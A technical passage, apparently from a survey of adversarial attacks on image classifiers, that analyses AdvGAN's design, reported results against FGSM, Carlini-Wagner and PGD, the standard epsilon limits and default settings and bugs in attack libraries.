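Training the discriminator raises this value, and training the generator lowers it. If D assigns a probability of being real of 0.9 to original images and 0.2 to altered images, the value is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until D assigns 0.5 to both, the value falls to −1.39.

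The third loss penalises large perturbations:

L_hinge = average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − B)

B is the hinge bound, the L2 length up to which a perturbation costs nothing. With B = 3, a perturbation of length 2 adds no penalty and one of length 3.5 adds 0.5. (Xiao and colleagues write this bound as c, but it is unrelated to the Carlini-Wagner trade-off constant.) The full objective is a weighted sum, which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises:

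L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge

A generator that never changed an image would do perfectly on realism and size, and only the misclassification loss would penalize it. The generator therefore barely alters the images, and the attack fails, if the weights α and β are too large, but the perturbations become large or unnatural if the weights are too small. The Carlini-Wagner attack has the same difficulty with its constant, but it searches for a suitable value for each image. In AdvGAN, the attacker fixes α and β in advance for all images.

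Carlini-Wagner keeps shrinking a perturbation until the image is near the decision boundary, but AdvGAN has no L2 penalty below B, so shrinking a perturbation that is already below B does little to reduce the generator's loss. AdvGAN is therefore closer to a fixed-budget attack, and its mean L2 distance would be a poor basis for comparing it with Carlini-Wagner.

Xiao and colleagues want the altered image to resemble real images of its original class, so that a 3 that the classifier labels as an 8 still looks like a 3. They write that they therefore draw the discriminator's real images from the true class. But the printed loss does not give the discriminator a class label. A discriminator trained on all ten digits together would also accept a 3 redrawn as a convincing 8, and only the limit on the perturbation's size would discourage that change.

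### One training step

The paper states the objective as a minimax problem and does not list the steps. In the alternating procedure that is usual for GANs, one step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and run them through the generator to get a perturbation for each.
2. Add each perturbation to its image.
3. Run the original and altered images through the discriminator, and adjust its parameters to separate them better.
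4. Run the altered images through the updated discriminator and the target model, and compute the three losses.
5. Backpropagate the weighted sum through both networks to the altered pixels, and from there into the generator.
6. Adjust the generator's parameters only, and go on to the next batch.

The part of step 5 that computes the gradient through the target model back to the pixels is the same kind of calculation that FGSM makes. FGSM uses this gradient to change the image, while AdvGAN propagates it further back to update the generator's parameters, so that the generator produces a better perturbation for this image and, after enough training, for others like it. But the same generator has to work for every image. If its perturbation fails on one, AdvGAN has no further steps to take, whereas Carlini-Wagner would raise c and try again.

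The target class appears only in the loss, not in the generator's input, so an attacker who wants to target every MNIST digit has to train ten generators. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) lists this retraining as one of the two main disadvantages of earlier generators, and its own generator takes the target class as a second input.

### What the paper states and what it leaves out

| Setting | Value in the paper |
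|---|---|
| Misclassification loss | Carlini-Wagner logit gap, κ = 0 |
| Realism loss in the experiments | Least squares |
| Optimiser | Adam |
| Batch size | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| L-infinity limit, MNIST | 0.3 |
| L-infinity limit, CIFAR-10 | 8 out of 255 |
| Weights α and β | Not given |
| Hinge bound | Not given |
| Length of training | Not given |
| Layers of the generator and discriminator | "Similar" to two earlier image-to-image networks |

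Anyone who repeats the experiments has to guess α, β and the hinge bound, which together determine the balance between attack success and perturbation size. A weak result for AdvGAN in a later paper may therefore come from a poor guess at these values.

Two of the printed formulas also need care. The realism loss contains logarithms, but the experiments used a least-squares version, which Xiao and colleagues chose for its better results and steadier training. In its usual form, the discriminator minimises

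average of (D(x) − 1)² + average of D(x + G(x))²

and the generator minimises the average of (D(x + G(x)) − 1)². The discriminator thus learns to output 1 for original images and 0 for altered ones, while the generator tries to bring the second output up to 1.

The logit gap appears in the paper as

max( max{f(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − f(x′)ₜ, κ )

where Carlini and Wagner have −κ at the end. At κ = 0 the two are identical. With κ = 5, however, the printed version stops improving while the target class is still 5 behind, when it should continue until the target is 5 ahead. Nor does the formula specify whether f means logits or probabilities. An implementation should use logits, as Carlini and Wagner did.

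A more serious mismatch is that the hinge loss limits the perturbation's L2 length during training, while the experiments limit its L-infinity distance during testing. For example, changing 100 pixels by 0.3 each and changing nine pixels by 1 each both give an L2 length of 3, so the hinge loss penalizes them equally, although only the first meets the MNIST limit of 0.3.

The perturbation must therefore be clipped, but the paper does not specify whether this is done during training or only afterwards. If it is clipped only afterwards, the generator never learns to work within the limit, and clipping may make some successful attacks fail. If it is clipped during training, no MNIST perturbation can have an L2 norm above 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, so a hinge bound above 8.4 would have no effect. The corresponding maximum for CIFAR-10 is 1.74.

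### Attacks with and without the target's parameters

The semi-white-box setting suits an attacker who has the target's parameters only long enough to train the generator. A researcher testing their own defence always has access, so they gain only speed from using AdvGAN.

When the attacker never sees the parameters, AdvGAN first needs a copy of the target. The attacker runs images through the black-box model b, records its outputs, and trains a local network f to reproduce them:

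minimise the average of H(f(x), b(x))

H is the cross-entropy between the two sets of outputs. The attacker trains the copy by distillation, which was also the basis of the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke. In the static version, the attacker trains the copy once on ordinary images and then trains a generator against it.

The weakness of a static copy is that it has learned to agree with the target only on ordinary images. The generator looks for inputs that the copy misclassifies, and it may find ones on which the copy and the target differ. The dynamic version repeats two steps to correct this:

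1. Train the generator and discriminator against the current copy.
2. Query the target on the original images and on the new adversarial examples, and train the copy to match both sets of answers.

Each time the generator exploits a mistake that only the copy makes, the second step corrects that mistake. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a black-box attack that does not depend on transfer, but the final examples are still made against the copy and have to fool the target. Unlike in an ordinary transfer attack, the attacker keeps correcting the copy with queries to the target. The paper does not report the number of queries, which would matter against a commercial system that charges for them or watches for unusual use.

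*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* reports success rates on three MNIST networks, labelled A, B and C, and two larger CIFAR-10 networks. Network C has the architecture that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2016.

| | MNIST A | MNIST B | MNIST C | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unmodified images | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
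| Success, semi-white-box | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Success, black-box, dynamic copy | 93.4% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Success, black-box, static copy | 30.7% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

AdvGAN's semi-white-box success rates are high, but they don't show that it is a stronger attack than FGSM or Carlini-Wagner on undefended networks, because the paper gives no rates for those two attacks on the same networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached every target on a network with C's architecture, though without a fixed limit on the perturbation.

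Updating the copy helped most on CIFAR-10, where it raised the success rate from about 10% to about 80%. On MNIST the benefit varied widely. The local copy had the same architecture as network C, and the static attack did far better on C than on A or B. An attacker who happens to choose the right architecture needs the updates much less, so the C column does not represent an attacker who knows nothing about the target. The paper's text gives the static rates as 30% for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR-10, the lowest figures in each group.

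Bai and colleagues compare their generator with these semi-white-box rates, but they appear to have swapped the two CIFAR-10 networks when copying the rates. Their table lists AdvGAN at 99.3% on the ResNet and 94.7% on the Wide ResNet, and their own generator at 95.39% and 95.84%. With the published AdvGAN figures, their generator has the higher rate on the ResNet and the lower rate on the Wide ResNet, the reverse of what their table shows.

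### What the discriminator adds

Other researchers had already trained networks to output adversarial perturbations. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, the discriminator distinguishes AdvGAN from P-ATN, an earlier generator that used a plain distance penalty. Xiao and colleagues tested the discriminator's contribution on MNIST by removing parts of the objective while keeping the perturbation limit at 0.3.

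| Training objective | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| L_adv + L2 length of the perturbation | 86.2% |
| L_adv + L_hinge | 91.1% |
| L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge | 98.3% |

Penalizing perturbations only when their size exceeds B, instead of always pushing them to be smaller, raised the attack success rate by 4.9 percentage points. This makes sense because the generator no longer sacrifices successful attacks to shrink perturbations that are already small enough. Adding the discriminator raised the rate by another 7.2 points, which is harder to explain, since requiring realism restricts the generator and shouldn't make the classifier easier to fool.

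The discriminator may steady the training, or the full version may have had better-weighted loss terms. As printed, both simpler objectives give their two terms equal weight, and the paper doesn't mention a search for better values. Carlini and Wagner's tests of c showed that a fixed weight of this kind can strongly affect success. The experiment also covers only one dataset, with no repeated runs, so the 98.3% is better evidence for the full method than for the discriminator alone.

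Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the altered images looked realistic to people. They attacked Inception v3 on 100 images from an ImageNet-compatible set, each with a random wrong class as its target and an L-infinity limit of 0.01. Every attack succeeded. They then showed pairs of original and altered images to 50 online workers, who saw each pair for two seconds and chose the more realistic image. The workers picked the altered image in 49.4% of 500 choices, about the rate expected from guessing.

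The workers evidently could not tell the images apart, but that may be entirely because the limit was so small. On the 0–1 scale, 0.01 is between two and three brightness levels, which is hard to see whichever attack produced the change. The study did not include FGSM or Carlini-Wagner images for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the discriminator contributed to the result.

### How fast it is

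Xiao and colleagues report that generating 1,000 adversarial examples took less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and over 3 hours with the optimisation attack. AdvGAN needs only a forward pass through the generator, with no backward pass, so a small generator can be even faster than FGSM. Bai and colleagues repeat these figures and add 0.7 seconds for PGD.

AdvGAN's figure excludes the time to train the generator, which the paper does not report. Suppose training took one hour. Carlini-Wagner takes three hours per 1,000 images, or 10.8 seconds per image, so AdvGAN would take less total time after about 330 images. Compared with FGSM, AdvGAN saves at most 0.06 seconds per 1,000 images, so it would need at least 60 million images to make up the hour. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so for a single evaluation AdvGAN would save time compared with Carlini-Wagner but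 not with FGSM. Testing all ten target classes multiplies the training time by ten.

The paper's abstract suggests that fast generation could speed up adversarial training. But a generator learns the weaknesses of one fixed model, and adversarial training constantly changes the target model. The defender would have to keep retraining the generator alongside the classifier, and the 0.01 seconds does not include that retraining time. Xiao and colleagues did not run this experiment.

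### The comparison under defences

The paper's main claim of superiority over FGSM and Carlini-Wagner rests on networks with adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues trained a defended version of each network in three ways:

- FGSM training adds FGSM examples made on the network itself.
- Ensemble training also adds FGSM examples made on two other networks.
- Iterative training uses the many-step examples of Mądry and colleagues.

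Xiao and colleagues then made adversarial examples on the undefended version and tested them on the defended ones. The attacker in this scenario doesn't know a defence exists. They acknowledge that this is a weaker threat model than a direct attack, but argue that an attack which still succeeds must be robust. The table gives the success rates in per cent for FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AdvGAN, in that order.

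| Network | FGSM training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 4.3 / 4.6 / 8.0 | 1.6 / 4.2 / 6.3 | 4.4 / 3.0 / 5.6 |
| MNIST B | 6.0 / 4.5 / 7.2 | 2.7 / 3.2 / 5.8 | 9.0 / 3.0 / 6.6 |
| MNIST C | 2.7 / 3.0 / 18.7 | 1.6 / 2.2 / 13.5 | 1.6 / 1.9 / 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 13.1 / 11.9 / 16.0 | 10.0 / 10.3 / 14.3 | 22.8 / 21.4 / 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | 5.0 / 7.6 / 14.3 | 4.7 / 8.4 / 13.9 | 14.9 / 13.9 / 20.8 |

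AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception is MNIST network B with iterative training, where FGSM succeeded on 9.0% of images and AdvGAN on 6.6%. The paper's text says without qualification that AdvGAN's rates are higher.

Because all the examples came from undefended networks, these figures measure how well the attacks transfer, not how often each would succeed if it used the defended network's own gradients. AdvGAN's absolute success rates were also low. It failed on at least 70% of images in every case and on more than 90% for MNIST networks A and B.

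The conditions were close to the worst possible for Carlini-Wagner. The attack ran at κ = 0, where its examples are least likely to transfer, and it used little of the permitted change. Its L2 perturbations on MNIST averaged 1.76 in 2016, while a limit of 0.3 per pixel allows an L2 norm of up to 8.4. AdvGAN also used κ = 0, but nothing in its objective moves an image back toward the decision boundary, so its examples could lie further past it. A fair test of transfer would have raised κ until the Carlini-Wagner perturbations reached the limit.

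The high success rates against iterative training on CIFAR-10 are also surprising, because this is normally the strongest of the three defences. Some of the successes may be images that the network would have misclassified without an attack. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unmodified images. If Xiao and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success, these errors would raise the rates of all three attacks. Their paper reports neither the defended networks' accuracy on unmodified images nor whether an attack on these networks had to produce the target class to count as a success.

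In a second comparison, the attacker had no access to the model's parameters. AdvGAN trained a copy of MNIST network B with the dynamic method, while FGSM and Carlini-Wagner made their examples on network A. On the defended versions of B, AdvGAN succeeded on 10.3% to 12.2% of images and the other two on 2.4% to 3.5%. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN beat the better of the other two by between 1 and 3 percentage points. Only AdvGAN queried the model under attack, so these differences reflect both the queries and the generator.

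On the same three defended networks, the black-box version also did better than the semi-white-box version, which had succeeded on only 5.8% to 7.2% of images. Examples made on an imitation of B transferred better than examples made on B itself. The imitation had network C's architecture, and AdvGAN's lead in the table is also largest on C. The choice of source network thus seems to affect these rates about as much as the choice of attack.

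Wiyatno and colleagues caution that the results might not hold more broadly because the defended networks had trained only on FGSM examples. That describes two of the three defences, but not the third, iterative training. A more important limitation is that the comparison does not include PGD among the attacks.

Bai and colleagues later added PGD to the same kind of test. On MNIST network A, PGD succeeded on 20.6%, 11.5% and 11.1% of images under the three defences, well above AdvGAN's rates. On network C, AdvGAN had the higher rates, with 12.6% to 18.7% against 9.9% to 10.7% for PGD. On CIFAR-10, PGD had the higher rate in four of six cases, all by small margins. The MNIST figures that Bai and colleagues give for the other attacks match those of Xiao and colleagues, so they probably copied these figures and may have run PGD on differently trained networks.

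Bai and colleagues report AdvGAN success rates of 9.0% to 10.2% on CIFAR-10, against 13.9% to 29.5% in the original paper. A rate near 10% is suspicious in a targeted attack with ten classes. About a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class, so a network unaffected by the attack would still show 10% success if the count included them. Bai and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these images, but the near-zero rates for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner in some cells suggest that they did for at least those attacks.

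### The MNIST challenge

The *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) offered a common test for attacks. Its organisers trained an MNIST network on PGD examples with ε = 0.3 and published its architecture and training code, but kept its parameters secret until October 2017. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The organisers then measured the network's accuracy on these images, with lower accuracy meaning a better attack.

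AdvGAN reduced the accuracy to 92.76%, the best black-box result. When the paper's abstract says the attack "placed the first with 92.76% accuracy", the figure is the attacked network's accuracy, not the attack's success rate. The network got only 7.24% of the altered images wrong, including any it would have misclassified anyway. The runner-up used PGD on three other networks with the same kind of training and left an accuracy of 93.54%, a difference of 78 images.

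Entrants could query the secret network only by submitting a file and receiving the predictions for it, so dynamic distillation, which worked well in the paper's other experiments, was hardly practical here. The paper does not specify which model the winning generator was trained on.

For a white-box test, Xiao and colleagues attacked a second PGD-trained network whose parameters the organisers had published from the start. The organisers later ran their own white-box attacks on the formerly secret network. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

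| Attack | Public network, Xiao and colleagues | Formerly secret network, challenge results |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 95.23% | 96.36% |
| FGSM, logit gap | 96.29% | 96.40% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 93.66% | 92.52% (100 steps) |
| PGD, logit gap | 93.79% | 93.04% (100 steps) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.69% | – |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% | – |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 50 restarts | – | 89.62% (100 steps) |
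| PGD, logit gap, 50 restarts | – | 89.71% (100 steps) |
| Best entry, 2021 | – | 88.00% |

In the paper's comparison, AdvGAN beats PGD by 4.7 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps or restarts, but their figures are close to those for a single run. On the other network, 50 restarts lowered the accuracy under PGD from 92.52% to 89.62%, only 0.7 points above AdvGAN's result. Most of AdvGAN's lead is therefore probably due to how little computation PGD used.

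The two columns come from different networks, so the 0.7-point gap doesn't show which attack is stronger. AdvGAN's result is still good, because a trained generator needs one pass per image, while PGD with 50 restarts of 100 steps needs 5,000 gradient calculations. Between May 2018 and August 2021, the organisers listed 12 white-box entries that reduced the formerly secret network's accuracy to below 88.93%, and the best of them left it less than one point below that figure.

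## 2016 to 2026: why papers choose these baselines and what settings they use

Researchers who use FGSM or Carlini-Wagner as a baseline rarely have to write the attack themselves, because several free software libraries include both. The default limit for Carlini-Wagner ranges from 50 to 90,000 optimisation steps per image, depending on the library, so two papers that keep the defaults can report "Carlini-Wagner" results from attacks of very different strength.

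### Why papers use each attack

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* divides attacks by purpose. Some look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and in 2019 the paper considered Carlini-Wagner the best of these for L2 distance. Others, such as the one-step attack FGSM, are fast enough to run during training, although the paper says that training on one-step examples does not make a model more robust to white-box attacks.

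FGSM is popular because it needs only one gradient per image and has one main setting, ε. Without a random start, it also gives the same result every time. Newcomers tend to learn it early. Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial calls it "one of the first and most popular attack methods" and uses it as its only example. Because FGSM is weak, beating it is little evidence that a new attack is strong. It is more useful for finding mistakes, since a many-step attack that does worse than FGSM at the same ε probably has a bug or a badly chosen step size.

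Carlini and Wagner offered their attack as a minimum test for new defences. A comment in Carlini's code makes a stronger recommendation, that it "should be used as the primary attack to evaluate potential defenses". The documentation for later libraries gives similar advice. The page for the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, *art.attacks.evasion*, lists it "among the primary attacks" for evaluating defences. CleverHans' *attacks module* recommends it because it finds adversarial examples on many defences that resist other attacks, but notes that it is often much slower.

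Papers use AdvGAN to represent attacks that must be trained first but then run almost instantly. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* presents this speed as an advantage. A paper that proposes a new generator naturally compares it with AdvGAN, the most similar existing attack. Bai and colleagues made this comparison for AI-GAN, and Karantonis (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks with AdvGAN and AdvRaLSGAN*, made it for a version of AdvGAN with a different discriminator loss.

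AdvGAN is harder to obtain than the other two attacks. It is missing from the Foolbox library's list of attacks and from the reports that describe CleverHans and Torchattacks, so researchers have to write their own version or rely on somebody else's. A library function for FGSM needs only a model and some images, while AdvGAN also needs a training set, two more networks and a training run.

### Where ε = 0.3 and ε = 8/255 come from

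Most fixed-budget tests use ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the limits that Mądry and colleagues used in their 2017 paper and in the public challenges that followed it. The challenges helped standardize these limits because entries with larger changes broke the rules and entries with smaller ones were at a disadvantage. Later papers had to use the same limits for their results to be comparable with the published ones. AdvGAN's designers adopted both limits, and Karantonis's code applies them automatically.

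Earlier papers had used both of Mądry and colleagues' numbers. Papernot and McDaniel tested defensive distillation with FGSM at ε = 0.3 on MNIST in 2016, and Kurakin and colleagues used ε values of 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale for ImageNet photographs.

Neither limit has a strong justification. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, which makes 0.3 acceptable, but also 0.2 or 0.35. Their argument does not apply to photographs, where intermediate shades carry information. This is presumably why the CIFAR-10 limit is almost ten times smaller.

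The choice of ε strongly affects the results. In one public re-implementation of AdvGAN for MNIST, the success rate across the ten target classes ranged from 96% to 99.6% at ε = 0.3, and from 43% to 87% at ε = 0.2. Nearly all attacks succeed on an undefended network at 0.3, so a ranking of attacks at that value may change at 0.2. Reporting results at several values of ε avoids this problem, and for FGSM it takes almost no extra computation.

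### Errors of scale

How large a given ε is depends on the pixel scale. The table shows the effect of using a familiar value on images with a different scale.

| ε entered | Scale of the images | Equivalent on the 0–1 scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 255 | 0.001 | Less than one brightness level, so rounding removes it |
| 8 | 0 to 1 | 8 | Every pixel that moves becomes pure black or white |
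| 0.3 | −1 to 1 | 0.15 | Half the intended limit |
| 8/255 | CIFAR-10 divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 0.008 | Two brightness levels instead of eight |

Somebody will probably notice the first two errors because they are so large, but the last two produce believable results. In the AdvGAN re-implementation for MNIST, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time with pixels scaled from −1 to 1 and about 99% with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The developers attribute the difference to normalisation. If they kept the limit at 0.3 in both cases, the test with pixels from −1 to 1 allowed only half as large a change, which could explain much of the gap.

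In *Torchattacks*, a report on a PyTorch library of attacks, Kim (2020) requires images scaled from 0 to 1 and tells users to make normalisation the first layer of the model. This layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the model can take unnormalised pixel values. Backpropagation runs through the layer, so the attack gets the gradient with respect to those pixel values, and ε still limits how much they change.

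Ignoring the instruction can also make an attack look too strong. After the usual MNIST normalisation, black is −0.42 and white is 2.82. The Carlini-Wagner function in Torchattacks clips the starting image's pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. On the original scale, this turns black into a dark grey of 0.13 and white into a mid-grey of 0.44. The image loses most of its contrast before the attack's first step, and any errors this causes would count as successes for the attack.

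Carlini's code instead requires pixels between −0.5 and 0.5. It doubles them and applies the inverse of tanh, which is defined only for numbers between −1 and 1. If a user supplies images scaled from 0 to 1, every pixel brighter than mid-grey gives an undefined value. Subtracting 0.5 from the images and having the model add it back fixes this. L2 distances stay the same, because the range from black to white is still 1. On a scale from −1 to 1, the distances would double, and the attack's average of 1.76 on MNIST would become 3.52.

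### Default settings in the libraries

The table lists the defaults for FGSM and for the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. ARES is another library, and its default of 1,000 classes suggests its developers had ImageNet in mind. A dash means the entry does not apply or the documentation cited here covers only Carlini-Wagner.

| Code | FGSM ε | κ | First c | Rounds × steps | Most steps per image | Learning rate |
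|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | – | 0 | 0.001 | 9 × 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.01 |
| Foolbox | No default | 0 | 0.001 | 9 × 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.01 |
| CleverHans | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | 5 × 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 |
| ARES | – | 0 | 0.01 | 4 × 200 | 800 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Torchattacks | 8/255 | 0 | 1, fixed | 1 × 50 | 50 | 0.01 |

The only setting all six share is κ = 0. This value suits a search for small perturbations, but the resulting examples transfer poorly, so a transfer test with default settings will underestimate the attack.

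#### FGSM

Each default ε for FGSM suits only one of the two standard datasets. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.3 allows a change of 76 brightness levels, instead of the eight allowed by 8/255. On MNIST, FGSM with an ε of 8/255 will barely affect even an undefended network. Inkawhich's network still classified most digits correctly at ε = 0.1, about three times that limit. Foolbox is the safest because it requires the user to choose a value.

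Defaults also change between library versions. Snyk, a security company, reproduces what appears to be older Torchattacks code in which FGSM's default ε is 0.007. That number comes from the 2014 panda example, which used a different pixel scale. The current default is about 4.5 times as large, so the same line of code can give very different results depending on which version is installed.

The label that FGSM uses to compute the loss is also a setting. CleverHans and Adversarial Robustness Toolbox use the model's own prediction by default, so that the perturbed image doesn't reveal the correct label. Torchattacks takes labels from the user. Predicted and correct labels give the same result on images that the model classifies correctly. On an image that it misclassifies, a step away from the predicted label can restore the right answer, so robust accuracy may be higher than it would be with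 the correct labels.

CleverHans also leaves FGSM's output unclipped unless the user supplies a valid pixel range.

Some libraries can search for the smallest ε that works, which makes FGSM a minimum-norm attack. By default, the search in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox starts at 0.1 and rises in steps of 0.1 up to 0.3. When Carlini and Wagner searched more finely on CIFAR-10, FGSM's successful perturbations averaged 0.029. The default search would overstate most of these at least threefold. An older attack in Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, tries 1,000 sizes by default.

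#### The number of Carlini-Wagner steps

The numbers in the table are upper limits, because most implementations can stop early. In Carlini's code, early stopping checks the loss ten times per round and ends the round if the loss has not fallen by at least 0.01% since the previous check. CleverHans and Foolbox turn early stopping on by default. According to the CleverHans documentation, stopping the closely related elastic-net attack early saves much time but hurts performance, particularly on ImageNet.

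Carlini and Wagner found that the attack usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps of a round, so CleverHans's cut to 1,000 steps is reasonable. Its limit of five rounds restricts the attack more. In the simple model used earlier, where the attack needs c to be at least 0.375, Carlini's nine rounds narrowed this threshold to between 0.353 and 0.381. If CleverHans updates c in the same way, it tries 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55 and 0.325, which narrows the threshold only to between 0.325 and 0.55.

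The learning rate has to suit the number of steps. According to the CleverHans documentation, a run with few iterations needs a larger learning rate and will produce larger perturbations. ARES follows this pattern, with 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.2. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox takes only ten steps per round but adds a line search, which tries up to five halvings or five doublings of the step size. Its 100 steps therefore take more computation than 100 steps of Adam at a fixed learning rate, but far less than 90,000 steps would.

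Torchattacks uses 50 steps with a small learning rate of 0.01. Kim's own example uses 100 steps. The older code that Snyk reproduces includes an attack, apparently Carlini-Wagner, that has the same learning rate and κ but allows up to 1,000 steps.

#### Fixing the trade-off constant

According to its documentation, Torchattacks omits the search for c because it takes too long. Papernot and colleagues also mention fixing c as a way to speed up the attack in CleverHans. How much worse the attack performs with a fixed c depends on the model.

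In the simple model, the target class starts G logits behind and gains g logits per unit of L2 distance. The attack minimises d² + c·max(G − g·d, 0). Before it reaches the boundary, it settles at a distance of d = c·g/2. The boundary lies at G/g, so the attack succeeds only if

c ≥ 2G / g²

The table applies this condition to the earlier example and to two variations of it.

| Model | G | g | Distance to boundary | c needed | Result with c = 1 |
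|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Succeeds |
| Same model, all logits divided by 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3.75 | Fails |
| Boundary twice as far away | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Fails |

Dividing every logit by 10 doesn't change the classifier's answers or decision boundaries, but the attack now fails. A defence that happens to produce small logits would look robust just because of their scale. In the last row, the model really is more robust, but the attack finds no adversarial example even though one exists at a distance of 1.5. A fixed c is therefore most likely to fail on the models that a defence paper wants to test. A search over c would have found a larger value, and the attack would have succeeded in both cases.

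#### Faults in the code

The Torchattacks code for Carlini-Wagner has two further problems, which more steps would not solve. The first is that it cannot change pure black or pure white pixels. Under the attack's tanh change of variables, a pure black pixel corresponds to a w of minus infinity, where the slope of tanh is zero, so the optimiser gets no gradient. The same happens with white pixels at plus infinity. Carlini's code avoids this by shrinking the pixel range slightly, but the Torchattacks code does not. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, so the attack can change little more than the grey edges of the strokes. Photographs contain fewer such pixels, so the problem affects them less.

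The second problem affects negative logits. To find the highest logit among the other classes, the code multiplies the excluded class's logit by zero and takes the maximum. If all the remaining logits are negative, the maximum is that zero. For example, if the correct class has a logit of 5 and the best wrong class has −2, the true gap is 7, but the code computes 5. Once the attack has lowered the correct class's logit to 0, the computed gap is zero and the attack stops changing the logits, even if the wrong class's logit is still lower. In a targeted attack, a target with a negative logit counts as 0, so the attack doesn't try to raise it. Carlini's code prevents this by subtracting 10,000 from the excluded class's entry.

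Adding the same constant to every logit can determine whether the attack works here, even though it should have no effect because it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Implementations also differ in what they return when the attack fails, which can distort the reported results. Torchattacks returns the original image, at a distance of zero, so averaging distances over all the returned images makes the perturbations look smaller the more often the attack fails. Carlini's code returns an array of zeros, which is a uniform mid-grey image on its pixel scale. The classifier will probably misclassify that image, so a script that only measures accuracy on the returned images may count the failure as a success. With either implementation, the researcher has to separate successes from failures before calculating any results.

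#### PGD defaults

Foolbox's default PGD settings also match those that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, with 40 steps of size ε/30, which the documentation explains as 0.01/0.3. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, each step moves a pixel by about a quarter of a brightness level, and the 40 steps add up to 1.33ε, compared with 5ε for the settings that Mądry and colleagues used to test CIFAR-10 networks.

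### AdvGAN in public code

People who re-implement AdvGAN choose their own values for the settings that its designers did not specify, and a paper that uses their code also uses those values.

Karantonis lists the following settings, whose values users set in a configuration file:

| Setting in the code | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Alpha | Weight of the realism loss |
| Beta | Weight of the hinge loss |
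| Gamma | Weight of the misclassification loss, which is fixed at 1 in the 2018 paper |
| Kappa | Confidence in the logit gap |
| c | Hinge bound |
| Maximum perturbation | L-infinity limit: 0.3 for MNIST, 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet photographs |
| Updates per batch | How often the discriminator and the generator each learn |
| Epochs and learning rate | Length and speed of training |

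The balance of the objective depends only on the ratios between its three weights. Multiplying all three by ten leaves the best generator unchanged, and Adam would train it in nearly the same way because it rescales its steps. A reported value of α therefore can't be interpreted without β and γ.

The MNIST re-implementation tested at 0.2 and 0.3 trains for 15 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 128. Its learning rate starts at 0.001 and falls by a factor of ten every five epochs. The developers had to depart from their reading of the original design in two ways. They removed a final ReLU layer from the generator because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the generator could only brighten pixels. With that layer, untargeted success was only about 10%. They also clipped both the perturbation and the altered image during training, and found that training did not converge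 otherwise. The original paper leaves this point open, and the evidence here comes from a single implementation.

Karantonis's results show how weak a re-implemented baseline can be. The table gives the target's accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Target | Published AdvGAN | Karantonis's AdvGAN | Karantonis's new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended network | – | 85.49% | 89.76% |
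| MNIST challenge, secret network | 92.76% | 98.12% | 97.96% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended network | – | 84.14% | 81.77% |
| CIFAR-10 challenge, secret network | – | 86.60% | 86.33% |
| ImageNet photographs, Inception v3 | 0% | 70% | 70% |

On the MNIST challenge, the re-implementation left the accuracy more than five percentage points higher than the published attack did. Karantonis suggests that much of the difference comes from the code's omission of distillation, which AdvGAN uses to copy a black-box target. The omission cannot explain the last row, where the attacker had the target's parameters. Inception v3 classified about 95% of the unmodified photographs correctly. The published attack fooled it every time, but the re-implementation lowered its accuracy by only 25 points. Karantonis guesses that the original generator or target had different training data.

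The new version beats the re-implemented AdvGAN by 0.16 points, or 16 images out of 10,000, on the secret MNIST network. It is 5.2 points behind the published AdvGAN, and on the undefended MNIST network it does worse than the version it was meant to improve. A comparison with only the re-implementation would not have shown the 5.2-point gap. Researchers who use AdvGAN as a baseline should therefore first check that their implementation reproduces a published result.

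### Why one limit does not suit all three attacks

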